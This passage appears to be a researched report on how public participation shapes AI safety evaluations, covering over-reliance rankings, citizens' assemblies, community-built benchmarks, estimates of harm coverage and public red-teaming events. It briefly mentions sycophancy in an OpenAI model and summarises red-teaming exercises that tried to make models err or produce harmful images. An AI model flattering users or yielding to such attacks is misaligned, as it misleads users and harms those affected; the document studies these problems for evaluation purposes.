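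The ranking of specific risks is more useful for choosing tests. Misuse ranked first, and advanced AI ranked above diversity and inclusion, which is relevant to the worry that public involvement would divert effort from dangerous-capability evaluations. But misuse includes risks from biological weapons to misinformation, so a developer cannot use its rank to decide which of those to test first.

Over-reliance also looks less dominant in the category rankings. CIP placed its suggested tests for over-reliance under cognitive impact, which came twelfth. That category's average is unreliable because it covers only three statements, but the claim that the public put over-reliance first is itself based largely on one popular statement.

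A pairwise vote also forces people to rank options that may not need ranking. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) points out that such comparisons may not be useful when options can be equally important and choosing one does not rule out another. This is often true of tests, as CIP had said. A low score shows only that people preferred other statements, and they may still have thought the harm large enough to test for. A ranking also cannot show how likely a harm can be before people find it unacceptable.

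### The roundtable and OpenAI's reply

CIP invited voters to volunteer for a discussion with OpenAI. It contacted the first few volunteers, spoke to each for 15 to 30 minutes and chose six. These six could explain what was unclear from the votes, but they were not a representative group.

One participant, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people unable to remember routes. She worried that people would lose the ability to think critically and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another feared that AI would come to make better decisions than people, that governments would rely on it, and that people would lose control over their lives. Neither harm depends on the AI being wrong, so a test of whether users accept false answers would miss both.

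CIP's definition of over-reliance included people taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's outputs uncritically and neglecting other sources of information. Only one of its six recommendations was for new evaluations, which would measure over-reliance. CIP suggested comparing how often people believe the same false claim from a chatbot and from a person, and running longer studies of how people's skills change. The other five recommendations covered monitoring models after release, enforcing usage rules, sharing data on how people use AI, public education and further public consultation. CIP acknowledged that the top concerns mostly went beyond what evaluations could address.

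In its reply, printed in the same report, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed "more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation", and noted that its GPT-4 System Card, published in March 2023, already discussed the risk. The Citizens Foundation, which provided the voting platform, argues in *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) that the public expanded the experts' agenda. On over-reliance, however, participants gave more weight to a risk that OpenAI had already identified.

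The company listed other work, including grants to ten teams experimenting with public input, and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. But as Democracy Technologies observed, it named no specific steps. The Collective Intelligence Project had advertised much more. *Alignment Assemblies*, its web page about the pilots, said the results "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria".

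Anthropic made a firmer commitment in a companion project, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. It agreed in advance to train an experimental model on the results, and then trained one on 75 principles. The public never got to use the model, but anyone could see what the participants had changed. OpenAI had agreed only to listen and respond to the participants in its own project, so their influence on later tests is much harder to trace.

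### Did over-reliance tests follow?

OpenAI added a related test, for emotional reliance, two years after CIP's report. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI credited clinicians and said that the categories built on its own earlier work, but did not mention the 2023 vote.

OpenAI's new test also covers attachment to ChatGPT, while the top statement in CIP's 2023 ranking was about relying on something one does not understand. CIP's voters had also judged a statement that people should not become "overly attached to AI chatbots as romantic partners or friends". It scored 37, among the five lowest of the 136 statements. If OpenAI had followed the ranking strictly, it would have had little reason to build its 2025 test.

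Another of the five lowest statements concerned sycophancy, the behaviour that took OpenAI by surprise in April 2025. CIP's report words it as a request that the model "does just repeat" what the user will agree with, apparently with a "not" missing. If voters saw that version, the low score may mean that they disliked sycophancy, but if they saw a corrected one, it means that they found other things more pressing. The score therefore doesn't show what the public thought about sycophancy.

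The form of over-reliance that came first is harder to test. Ibrahim and colleagues write that researchers have traditionally asked people for an answer, shown them a machine's advice and counted how often they switch. This works when there are two possible answers and one is right, but it works badly in long conversations. A chatbot may influence how someone sees a problem well before they decide anything, or a user may accept one part of an answer and reject another. The paper suggests alternatives such as planting errors to see whether users check them, comparing people's drafts with their final text, and following up days or weeks later.

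All of these need human participants, whereas OpenAI's test of emotional reliance needs only the model, which may help explain why the company adopted that test first. In 2025 Ibrahim and colleagues thought that valid methods for measuring over-reliance on chatbots were still lacking. Outside researchers have since run experiments of the kind CIP recommended, including the one in *The Decision to Verify*, but OpenAI's October 2025 announcement added no test for uncritical acceptance of answers.

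The exercise may still have had some influence. CIP's report thanks Lama Ahmad of OpenAI for her part in the partnership, and Ahmad also co-wrote the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, which calls for over-reliance to become a central research priority. However, the paper does not cite the 2023 exercise, and it draws on decades of earlier research into how people rely on machines. Ahmad may have carried the participants' concern into later work, or she may have joined both projects because she already shared it. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing which recommendations it accepted and why.

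In another pilot from the same year, Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute used a grant from OpenAI to ask around 1,000 people about their priorities for governing AI. They tested a form of this kind of follow-up that they called recursion, in which information passes repeatedly between decision-makers, communities and public discussions.

### Hearing the evidence first

Voting in pairs takes little time and requires no preparation. At the 2023 roundtable, one participant found out only during the discussion that chatbots did not generally learn directly from their conversations with users. He had already voted, and not knowing this could well have affected how he judged the risks.

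Citizens' assemblies and panels try to avoid this problem. Organisers draw members by lot, adjust the draw so the group resembles the population, and give members time to hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations. The Belgian Federal Government used this approach for a panel on AI in 2024. The panel met over three weekends under an oversight committee, and the organisers recorded members' attitudes before and after so readers can see whether the process changed those attitudes. Democracy Technologies judged that CIP's 2023 pilots fell short of the standards for such assemblies, partly because they took place only online and their final impact was unclear.

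An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland offers some evidence that people still worry about dependence after deliberating. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 citizens in November 2025 and also surveyed 734 residents (*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to the centre's *AI, good servant, bad master*, the members' central message was that AI should not make decisions autonomously in ways that weaken individual choice or create dependency. The six Americans had told OpenAI something similar two years earlier.

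The two groups agreed even though they were in different countries and were consulted by different methods, which suggests that the American result was not just an effect of popular wording. But the Swiss assembly was not choosing tests, and its 20 proposals included dedicated AI legislation and a federal AI office. Like the American voters, its members asked for governance as well as protection from particular harms.

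Assemblies are also slow. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that they can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility but should not diagnose technical incidents, which require quick analysis, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. An assembly could still help decide whether a developer should test for over-reliance.

### Public input since 2025

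The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has tried to combine discussion with much larger numbers of people. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six "Global Dialogues" that year, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. CIP used AI to translate and help run the discussions, and designed them so that people would encounter disagreement and trade-offs before giving their views. Participants in many countries were concerned about fairness and misinformation.

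The dialogues also covered experiences with AI, which a ranking of priorities leaves out. In one dialogue, 13.7 per cent of participants said they knew someone whose interactions with AI had been deeply concerning or reality-distorting. These reports are second-hand and cannot show how common such episodes are, because several participants may know the same person. Testers can still use them to identify a harm that deserves a proper study, even if most of the public would rank it low.

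CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to question their assumptions and "shape evaluation agendas". It does not name an evaluation that any of them added or changed as a result. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the British and American governments' decisions that year to focus their institutes on security. CIP and the British institute collaborated on a study of chatbots and political knowledge, but their collaboration does not show that the dialogues led to the study.

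A CIP project on political bias came closer to producing a test. It brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to discuss what an unbiased chatbot would do. The participants produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and CIP reports more than 70 per cent agreement across political groups on what counts as bias. The public helped decide the definition, test items and scoring rule, which the 2023 voters had left to others. A developer could run the resulting test directly, without guessing what people meant by a broad statement of concern.

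CIP runs such tests on a platform called Weval. It says that its evaluations influenced how companies tuned models and planned releases in 2025, but it does not name the models or decisions. It planned to follow the same people over time from 2026 and to publish a yearly index of public expectations. Repeating the questions matters because people's priorities may change as they gain experience with AI. The low score for attachment to chatbots, for example, dates from June 2023, just over six months after ChatGPT was released.

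A more basic objection is that a representative sample of the public can dilute the concerns of the people a system affects most with the opinions of those who have less at stake. Young (2025) raises this in *Participatory AI?* and adds that large exercises often produce rather abstract results. Repetition would not solve these problems, and pairwise voting makes the dilution worse because it records which statement someone prefers but not how strongly. A harm that is devastating for a few people can therefore lose repeatedly to one that mildly worries everybody.

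## Designing benchmarks with the people affected

Researchers can start with the people a harm affects most and build a test from what those people know, instead of surveying the general public. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) give the example of a chatbot that tells a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. The answer contains no insult or threat, so a filter for abusive language would let it through. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks their makers had defined beforehand. They recommend participatory design as one way to find other harms.

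To design a benchmark with the people affected, organisers recruit participants, ask them about the harms they know of and define the concept to measure. They then write test items or a scoring rubric (a list of criteria for judging an answer), check the draft with participants and run the test. Some recent projects follow a social science practice by settling the definition before building anything that produces a score. This lets people who could not write an automated test argue about what it should measure. Researchers still make most of the decisions.

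Participatory AI projects fairly often involve participants in evaluation, at least among projects that leave a public record. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 such projects and found that 57 involved participants in evaluation and 16 involved them in model training.

### Who gets invited

Organisers control recruitment, which determines whose knowledge can shape the test. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) write that participatory projects still face the practical problem of finding and engaging every relevant group. The DisaBench team held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people recruited through a disability network for employees. That network probably reached few disabled people who were out of work.

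In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether AI-generated images show culturally important objects appropriately. They recruited participants through their own networks: ten blind or low-vision people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both states in southern India. Researchers who belonged to these communities guided the choice of objects. For the British group, they picked a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Indian objects included the Mridangam, a drum, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. Participants could therefore describe what a good image of each object looks like, but they had no say in which objects were tested.

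Twenty-seven people is a small sample, and Johnson and colleagues do not claim that their findings hold for whole communities. They treat each participant as an expert on their own experience, not as a representative. This approach is well suited to gathering knowledge for a test, since even one blind person can point out that a screen is no use to them, but it is less suited to making the test legitimate, because ten people cannot decide for all blind people in Britain how pictures should portray them.

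Other projects reach communities through intermediaries. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) presents Samiksha, a benchmark of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam built by a partnership that included the Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers interviewed representatives of five civil society organisations (non-profits that represent groups such as consumers and patients), then paid 15 native speakers to write the questions.

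An organisation may speak for people who never chose it. The organisations stressed that their observations were no substitute for hearing from users, which Hamna and colleagues say supports their use of both organisations and native speakers. But the native speakers were 19 to 36 years old, 14 of the 15 had a university education, and all used chatbots regularly. An elderly villager who has never used a chatbot could be missing from both groups, although the benchmark covers elderly care and access to public clinics.

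### Drawing out the harms

People find it hard to describe a harm in the abstract, so organisers usually give them something to react to. Kwanele, a South African organisation, was building a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence. An account from the Mozilla Foundation describes two online workshops in which participants wrote scenes about someone seeking legal help and then worked out what could go wrong. One worry was that a dropped internet connection could force a survivor to tell their story again and relive the trauma. Testing the chatbot on a list of legal questions would not have revealed this harm, because it does not come from anything the chatbot writes.

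Disabled contributors to DisaBench came closer to having decision-making power. They could veto a category of harm that meant nothing to the people it would affect, even if testers could easily measure it. But each category also had to show up in models' outputs, so contributors could not keep a harm that testers had failed to reproduce. The final list has 12 categories, including pity, advice to hide a disability, and answers that reinforce a harmful pattern of thought, such as a list of outdoor dangers for someone afraid to leave home.

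For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) invited 23 journalism practitioners, including reporters, engineers and lecturers, to a one-day workshop. Participants discussed six uses of AI, such as summarising and fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and transparency. The researchers had chosen these topics from earlier research and a survey of the participants.

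The journalists thought existing benchmarks lacked context. They explained that a summary for readers should be engaging and the right length, while a reporter who uses one for research cares more about bias and sources. Some would accept lower accuracy from an internal tool than from one the public sees. A single score for summarising would hide these differences. The researchers took notes instead of recording the sessions, so that people could talk without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules. The record of what participants said therefore depends on what the note-takers thought important, although the researchers also photographed participants' sticky notes.

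### Defining the concept

Researchers can build a definition from participants' accounts or test an expert definition with participants. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with "erasure", using a definition from earlier work by Corvi and colleagues. Under that definition, a statement is erasure if it makes people or groups look more alike than they are, in a way that takes power from some of them and reinforces a harmful social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues list 12 patterns of erasure, such as denying that a group suffered or treating two groups as the same.

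Twenty-three people attended six two-hour workshops in New York. They gave examples from their own lives before they saw the experts' definition of erasure, then sorted statements into erasure, other harms and no harm, and later marked up the experts' text. They mostly agreed with the experts but found places where the definition was unclear. They did not see a women-only event as erasure, but they did see erasure in an event where trans women were told to make their own spaces, because this implied that trans women were not women.

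Participants also described harms that the definition did not cover. One was failing to credit a group for what it created, as when someone repackages mahjong as an original invention. The researchers propose adding this to the list. Another harm appears only across many answers. Participants discussed an AI system that kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples when users had not specified the characters. One participant said it would be erasure if the system still made that assumption after 100 prompts. A grader who read one story at a time would find nothing wrong, so testers would have to repeat the prompt many times and count how many of the couples were heterosexual.

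The researchers decided what to do with these suggestions, and acknowledge that they did not give participants full authority over the definition. Some participants saw erasure in labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA", which people can use to dismiss someone without listening. The researchers left open whether such labels count as erasure, because they refer to political positions rather than marginalised groups. That is defensible, but the participants leaned liberal, and a more conservative group might have argued more strongly that they do.

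Participants' agreement with the experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who saw the definition tended to say that it seemed reasonable. None of them gave an example of threatening to exclude a group, but they accepted this as erasure once they saw it on the list. The researchers therefore advise facilitators to ask directly what is missing. The project produced a definition but no test, so it cannot show whether the participants' changes would change how any model is judged.

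### Writing the questions and the rubric

Johnson and colleagues built a test. They showed participants real and AI-generated pictures of objects such as canes, asked which pictures could represent each object to the public and why, and turned the answers into yes-or-no criteria. A cane, for example, must be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not look like a wooden walking stick, which participants associated with sighted people. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion.

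For comparison, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person cannot use. Its rubric for the drum left out the black circular membrane that the instrument needs for its tone. It did much better on the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, so participants added more for some objects than for others. Participants also expressed preferences that a better-informed model could not have supplied. Notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and blind participants preferred pictures of the braille version because it emphasises their tactile culture.

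The researchers dropped the most disputed criteria to get a short list that participants broadly agreed on. Participants disagreed about whether a cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, for instance, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping disputed criteria could reproduce the dominant view within a community. They suggest further discussion among participants, or scoring methods that allow more than one right answer.

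Samiksha's rubric left out more of what people had said. The civil society organisations wanted a health chatbot to ask for missing details before answering, to reassure people without giving orders, and to take account of their family and social circumstances. Hamna and colleagues reduced this advice to four criteria that would suit almost any chatbot in any country: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. The test also covers single answers rather than conversations, so a model that sensibly asked for more information could lose marks for incompleteness.

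The communities' contribution remains mainly in the questions. The native speakers wrote 810 of them. One asked whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another came from a woman who had given birth by Caesarean, wanted a vaginal birth next time and was hearing from everyone that she should have another child. Many health benchmarks use medical exam questions, which rarely combine medicine with rumour and family pressure.

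The organisers still influenced what people wrote. A sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites. The team also adapted 260 questions from a real chatbot's logs into each language, but left them out of the evaluation, partly because many depended on earlier messages. The questions that remained were often less urgent than the ones people ask in practice.

### Checking and grading

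Ideally, organisers would take a draft rubric back to the participants. Johnson and colleagues held one-off workshops, so they checked the rubrics themselves. The rubrics matched the majority verdict on more than 80 per cent of the workshop images. But those verdicts had shaped the rubrics, and the researchers say that new images and judgements would have made a better check. Participants disagreed on a third of the images, so no rubric could have satisfied everyone. Hamna and colleagues plan to let civil society organisations review the topics, questions and rubrics in later rounds.

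Developers test models too often to bring participants back each time, so they want a grader that works without participants. Johnson and colleagues gave their rubrics to GPT-4o and compared its verdicts with those of the researchers who had led the workshops. Both graded 50 new images of each object, from five image generators.

| Object | Human passed | GPT-4o passed | Agreement | Agreement if a grader failed every image |
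|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human 78 to 88 per cent of the time. But the human failed most of the images, so a grader that failed every one would have agreed at least as often on five of the six objects. GPT-4o was usually too lenient. The human had failed about three in four of the notetaker images that GPT-4o passed.

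GPT-4o judged colour well, agreeing with the human 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white. It was worse at shape and arrangement, and agreed only 39 per cent of the time on whether braille was valid. Participants considered many of the features it judged badly very important, so automation lost much of what they had contributed. Johnson and colleagues reply that they were exploring whether automation was feasible, not trying to perfect it, and that researchers should expect to revise criteria until a grader can apply them. Newer models may well judge shapes better, but researchers would have to check them against human verdicts too.

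The human verdicts show differences between image generators. GPT Image-1's errors on the drum were mostly unusual decoration, while every image from DALL-E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion lacked the proper black membrane. GPT-4o's own rubric would have missed that fault. The researchers compared the content of the two sets of rubrics but did not report scoring the same images with both, so the study doesn't show whether the participants' rubrics would change which generator came first.

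Samiksha offers clearer evidence that the choice of grader can change the winner. Native speakers compared answers from three models and preferred Alibaba's Qwen3 overall. GPT-4o graded the same answers and ranked Sarvam-M, an Indian model, first. Both put Meta's Llama 3.1 last. When the team used Sarvam-M as a grader, it rated Qwen3's answers above its own. Human and automated scores had a correlation of only about 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The two automated graders had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other.

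The humans may have been wrong. They found accuracy hard to judge, and someone without medical training may prefer a clear wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. The automated graders also gave almost everything close to full marks, and correlations tend to be lower when scores bunch at the top of a scale. Hamna and colleagues want experts to judge accuracy and safety with a separate rubric. To keep costs down, they suggest that automated graders could sort the answers while people check the most important or risky ones.

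Kim and colleagues had four annotators with experience of disability label 525 answers from three models for DisaBench. Two annotators labelled each answer without knowing which model had written it. They disagreed about 143 answers, and their agreement on pity was barely better than chance. A fifth person, who had red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability, settled these disputes and judged 86 of the answers safe. The final decision on the disputed answers therefore went to someone outside the group whose knowledge the benchmark was meant to capture. The researchers say that future versions should use several adjudicators.

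In the final count, Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful answers 32.0 per cent of the time, Grok-3 22.9 per cent and Microsoft's Phi-4 16.0 per cent. Excluding the disputed answers does not change the order. Two standard filters flagged only 1 and 2 per cent of the answers annotators labelled harmful, but they mainly detect abusive or hateful text, so they are a poor baseline for measuring gains in coverage. All three authors work at Microsoft and acknowledge that they may have a motive to favour harms their employer can address. Microsoft researchers also worked on the image, erasure and Samiksha studies, which means much of this evidence comes from one developer's staff.

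### Participation and scale

Participants' pay varies widely across these projects. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 each and Indian participants 500 rupees, then worth less than £5. Hamna and colleagues paid native speakers 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation. They paid the civil society organisations nothing and kept the interviews short because the organisations had little time. They say they will develop a way to pay the organisations as the project grows.

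Low pay is one objection. Another, which Mushkani describes as common, is that participation becomes extractive when communities supply data or legitimacy but get no real influence or benefit in return. Cila, who reviewed research on participatory AI and justice, warns that participation can reinforce power imbalances even when organisers mean well. Johnson and colleagues accept that brief consultation carries this risk, though it also means less work for participants. They advise organisers to say plainly how they will use the results and what benefits participants can expect, since the consultation may not improve the models people use.

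Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Participation versus scale* that regulators, as well as academics and civil society, are pressing for affected communities to be involved. But a general-purpose model serves thousands of communities, and Johnson and colleagues concede that nobody could feasibly repeat their workshops for all of them. Each workshop would need a facilitator who knew the community well, and covering a thousand communities would produce tests for only 2,000 objects. Paying participants is a lesser obstacle. With nine participants per community at £75 each, a thousand communities would cost £675,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

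To save effort, Johnson and colleagues suggest having a language model draft each rubric, asking a few community members to correct it, and holding full workshops only where the draft was badly wrong. The saree rubric shows that this could work for some objects. But in the erasure workshops, Nguyen and colleagues found that people tended to approve definitions they were shown, so a quick review may miss problems that an open discussion would reveal.

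The journalists disagreed about whether they wanted a shared benchmark. Some hoped one would help newsrooms choose models and put pressure on developers, while others preferred guidance on building their own tests. Li and colleagues responded with an evaluation "cookbook", a set of three notebooks that use data from published news stories. A newsroom can substitute its own documents, prompts and measures of success. The notebooks can score models, but the researchers did not test whether the journalists' criteria would favour different models than existing benchmarks do.

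Data was another obstacle. Some organisations were willing to share internal data for research, but none would release it for a public benchmark. Participants also worried that developers would train models on published test data, which would inflate later scores. Private tests avoid both problems, but outsiders cannot check them or use them to compare models. Li and colleagues add that small local newsrooms may not have the staff to take part.

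*Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn't responsible*, from the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, concedes that community-driven methods may not scale or generalise, but argues that they give concrete information about where a model is useful. Young traces the tension between community methods and scale to firms and governments centralising decisions and deploying one system everywhere, and argues that communities can direct development towards problems they have. These arguments are more persuasive for a clinic deciding whether to adopt a chatbot than for a developer deciding whether to release a model worldwide.

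Kim and colleagues plan to release DisaBench's prompts through an open-source red-teaming tool that fits into existing safety tests, so that developers can use the benchmark too. They provide no automated grader because they think people with relevant experience of disability need to judge the answers. A developer without such people could run all 175 prompts but would have no sound way to score the results.

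## Whether wider participation finds harms that experts miss

The DisaBench team compared its annotators' judgements with those of two standard filters. The argument that wider participation adds knowledge needs a harder test, comparing the harms outsiders find with those experts have already listed.

### Measuring coverage

As a formula, coverage is:

coverage = total weight of the harms tested / total weight of all the harms that matter

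The share of harms that a set of tests covers depends on who weights the harms. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports how risky 1,100 people thought various developments in AI over the next ten years would be. Misuse by criminals scored 68.4, loss of human control 57.2, less need for relationships with other people 44.5 and loneliness 39.8. Suppose that only these four harms mattered and a developer tested for the first two. With the public's scores as weights, the tests would cover 60 per cent of the total (125.6 / 209.9). If the developer thought the first two harms were each ten times as important as each of the others, the same tests would cover 91 per cent (20 / 22).

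How much weight experts give a risk also depends on the question they are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists about 24 risks, using the Delphi method of questioning the same experts over several rounds. Over-reliance ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity. The researchers warn that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't.

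### Estimating the harms nobody has listed

The harms that matter include some that nobody has named yet. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on two lists of harms.

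Suppose experts list 40 harms, a lay group working separately lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The experts named 20 of the lay group's 30, or two-thirds. If they also named two-thirds of all harms, their 40 imply a total of 60:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The experts named 40 of the 60 harms and the lay group named 30, with 20 on both lists, so together they named 50 and missed ten. If every harm counts equally and someone builds a test for each one listed, adding the lay group raises coverage from 67 per cent to 83 per cent.

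The estimate assumes that a harm on one list is as likely as any other harm to be on the second. This assumption often fails because both groups read the same news and have some of the same blind spots, which makes the estimate too low. If another 20 harms were so obscure that neither group could think of them, the lists and the estimate would stay the same, but the true total would be 80 and the combined lists would cover only 62.5 per cent of it. The estimate can also be too high if experts think mainly about weapons and lay people about daily life, because their lists will then overlap less.

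Someone also has to decide which entries match. "Loss of critical thinking" on one list and "over-reliance" on the other could count as one harm or two. In the table, the lists stay at 40 and 30 entries and only the number of matches changes.

| Matches | Estimated total | Experts' coverage | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48 | 83% | 94% |
| 20 | 60 | 67% | 83% |
| 15 | 80 | 50% | 69% |
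| 10 | 120 | 33% | 50% |

The method also assumes that every entry is a real harm and that no new harms arise while the groups are working. It gives every harm equal weight. If the ten harms that only the lay group found and the ten that both groups missed each mattered a fifth as much as each harm on the experts' list, the lay group would add less than 5 percentage points to coverage instead of 17.

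### Lay and expert lists compared

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, collected 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model sorted the posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without starting from an existing list. Two researchers then compared the result with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines earlier expert lists. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 categories, partly covered eight and missed three. By the logic of the overlap example, the Reddit list covers about 54 per cent of all harms if only full matches count, or about 88 per cent if partial matches count too.

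Reddit users wrote too little about concentration of power or the welfare of AI systems for either to become a category in the Reddit list. That list includes cyberattacks but not weapons development. The MIT list lacks several harms that Reddit users described in detail, including unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, extra work for staff when managers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion.

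About 8,500 posts were about that grief. They surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert list they reviewed. But experts had not missed the harm completely, since the paper cites earlier research by De Freitas and Cohen on distress when companion services change. The posts showed how many people were writing about it and when, which the earlier research could not have shown.

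The method favours common complaints because the model built its categories from the 20,000 most frequent of about 43,000 themes, so a rare but severe harm could easily be left out. More than 70 per cent of the posts described harm to the person writing, and first-hand accounts cannot cover attacks that have not yet happened. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They did not help design anything, so the study supports the knowledge argument for listening to the public but does not give the public a say.

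In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans from a range of ethnic and age groups to imagine a use for AI and describe the harm if someone misused it or if it worked badly. The researchers compared the answers with an expert list of harms by Solaiman and colleagues. Participants raised distrust in institutions, distrust in AI and stalled progress, which were not on the list. One feared that a failing medical system would reduce trust in doctors. The experts paid more attention to environmental harm and to the labour used to produce AI's training data.

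Distrust in institutions came up in only 5 to 6 per cent of answers. Manipulation, misinformation and mental harm were more common worries about misuse, and experts already knew about all three. Some participants looked beyond everyday problems, with nearly 6 per cent mentioning human extinction when asked about misuse. How often people named a harm did not reliably show how bad they thought it was. About a third described economic harm from misuse and rated it 5.4 on average on an eight-point scale, while the six or so who described stalled progress rated that 7.5.

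Mun and colleagues also asked participants what harm would follow if nobody built the application. Ratings of that harm were a better predictor of whether participants wanted the application built than ratings of the harm from building it. An evaluation that looks only for harmful outputs cannot measure the harm of not building an application.

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people in the European Union to write a short story about how generative AI could damage the news within five years. The final sample had 35 news consumers, 41 content creators and 43 technology developers. All three groups wrote about job losses, errors, fake news and polarisation. Only consumers described mental harm and weariness with the news, only developers described losing control of AI, and only content creators worried about the line between journalism and advertising.

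Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Only the consumers raised copyright, for instance, although content creators have more to lose from it. If one person in 20 would think of a particular harm, a group of 35 would still miss it about one time in six. In addition, the developers were people with jobs in information technology, and probably few of them were specialists in AI safety.

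*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) used the same method with 106 Americans. About 38 per cent of their stories described harm to individuals and 25 per cent harm to society. One participant imagined a falling birth rate as chatbot users became isolated, and another imagined people abandoning religion. White participants described undesirable effects more often than others did (59 per cent against 44 per cent). The researchers call this result exploratory because the sample was small, but it suggests that the choice of participants could change which harms a study identifies.

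### What people volunteer and what they recognise

Lay people miss harms too. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans everyday situations involving a fictional chatbot. When the researchers asked half of them what could go wrong, 27 per cent of answers described made-up information and 28 per cent poor-quality output. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the improper collection of data, although both are common in public reports of AI incidents. They tended to notice faults that a user can see in an answer. The survey may have encouraged this, because most situations put the participant in the role of the chatbot's user, and people do not readily imagine themselves doing harm.

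Yet the public gave criminal misuse a high score when asked about it in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, and it ranked highest among the specific risks in the 2023 public ranking. People may take misuse seriously when someone mentions it but seldom think of it unprompted. Organisers should therefore ask open questions to find new harms, and show people a full list, including the harms experts have added, to learn how much weight they give each one.

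Concrete situations also drew out more kinds of harm. When Li, Bickersteth and colleagues asked about AI's effects in general, participants mostly mentioned harms to society, such as job losses. When the researchers described someone using a chatbot to cook for a friend with a nut allergy, participants thought of bodily injury. Examples can help too. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams of chatbot users traced the consequences of risks through three stages. Teams that began with risks brainstormed by simulated AI agents named more second- and third-stage consequences than teams that began with those suggested by practitioners. A longer list of harms may therefore result as much from the organisers' prompts as from the participants' backgrounds.

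### Public red-teaming

Outsiders can also look for harms by attacking a system. In August 2023, with White House support, organisers at DEF CON, a computer-security conference, invited the public to test eight language models. About 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models, according to a 2024 transparency report by Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event. Participants chose from 21 challenges set by the organisers, such as getting a model to make mathematical errors. They could therefore find new ways for a model to fail, but had little chance to propose a new kind of harm.

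Adversarial Nibbler, a competition that began in July 2023, asked the public for innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler* that automated checks had passed 14 per cent of the images that people judged harmful. This is good evidence that people catch failures that machines miss, but weaker evidence that the public catches failures that experts miss, because no professional team attacked the same generators for comparison.

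Later events recruited people for what they knew. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Project had election officials and other specialists test how five models answered voters' questions, and the specialists judged about half of the answers inaccurate. The next month, organisers in Greenwood, a historic Black district of Tulsa, combined red-teaming with trying out ways AI could be useful in Black residents' lives. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence invited 54 people from nine Asian countries, with backgrounds in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to look for cultural bias in four models. More of their successful attacks came in regional languages than in English.

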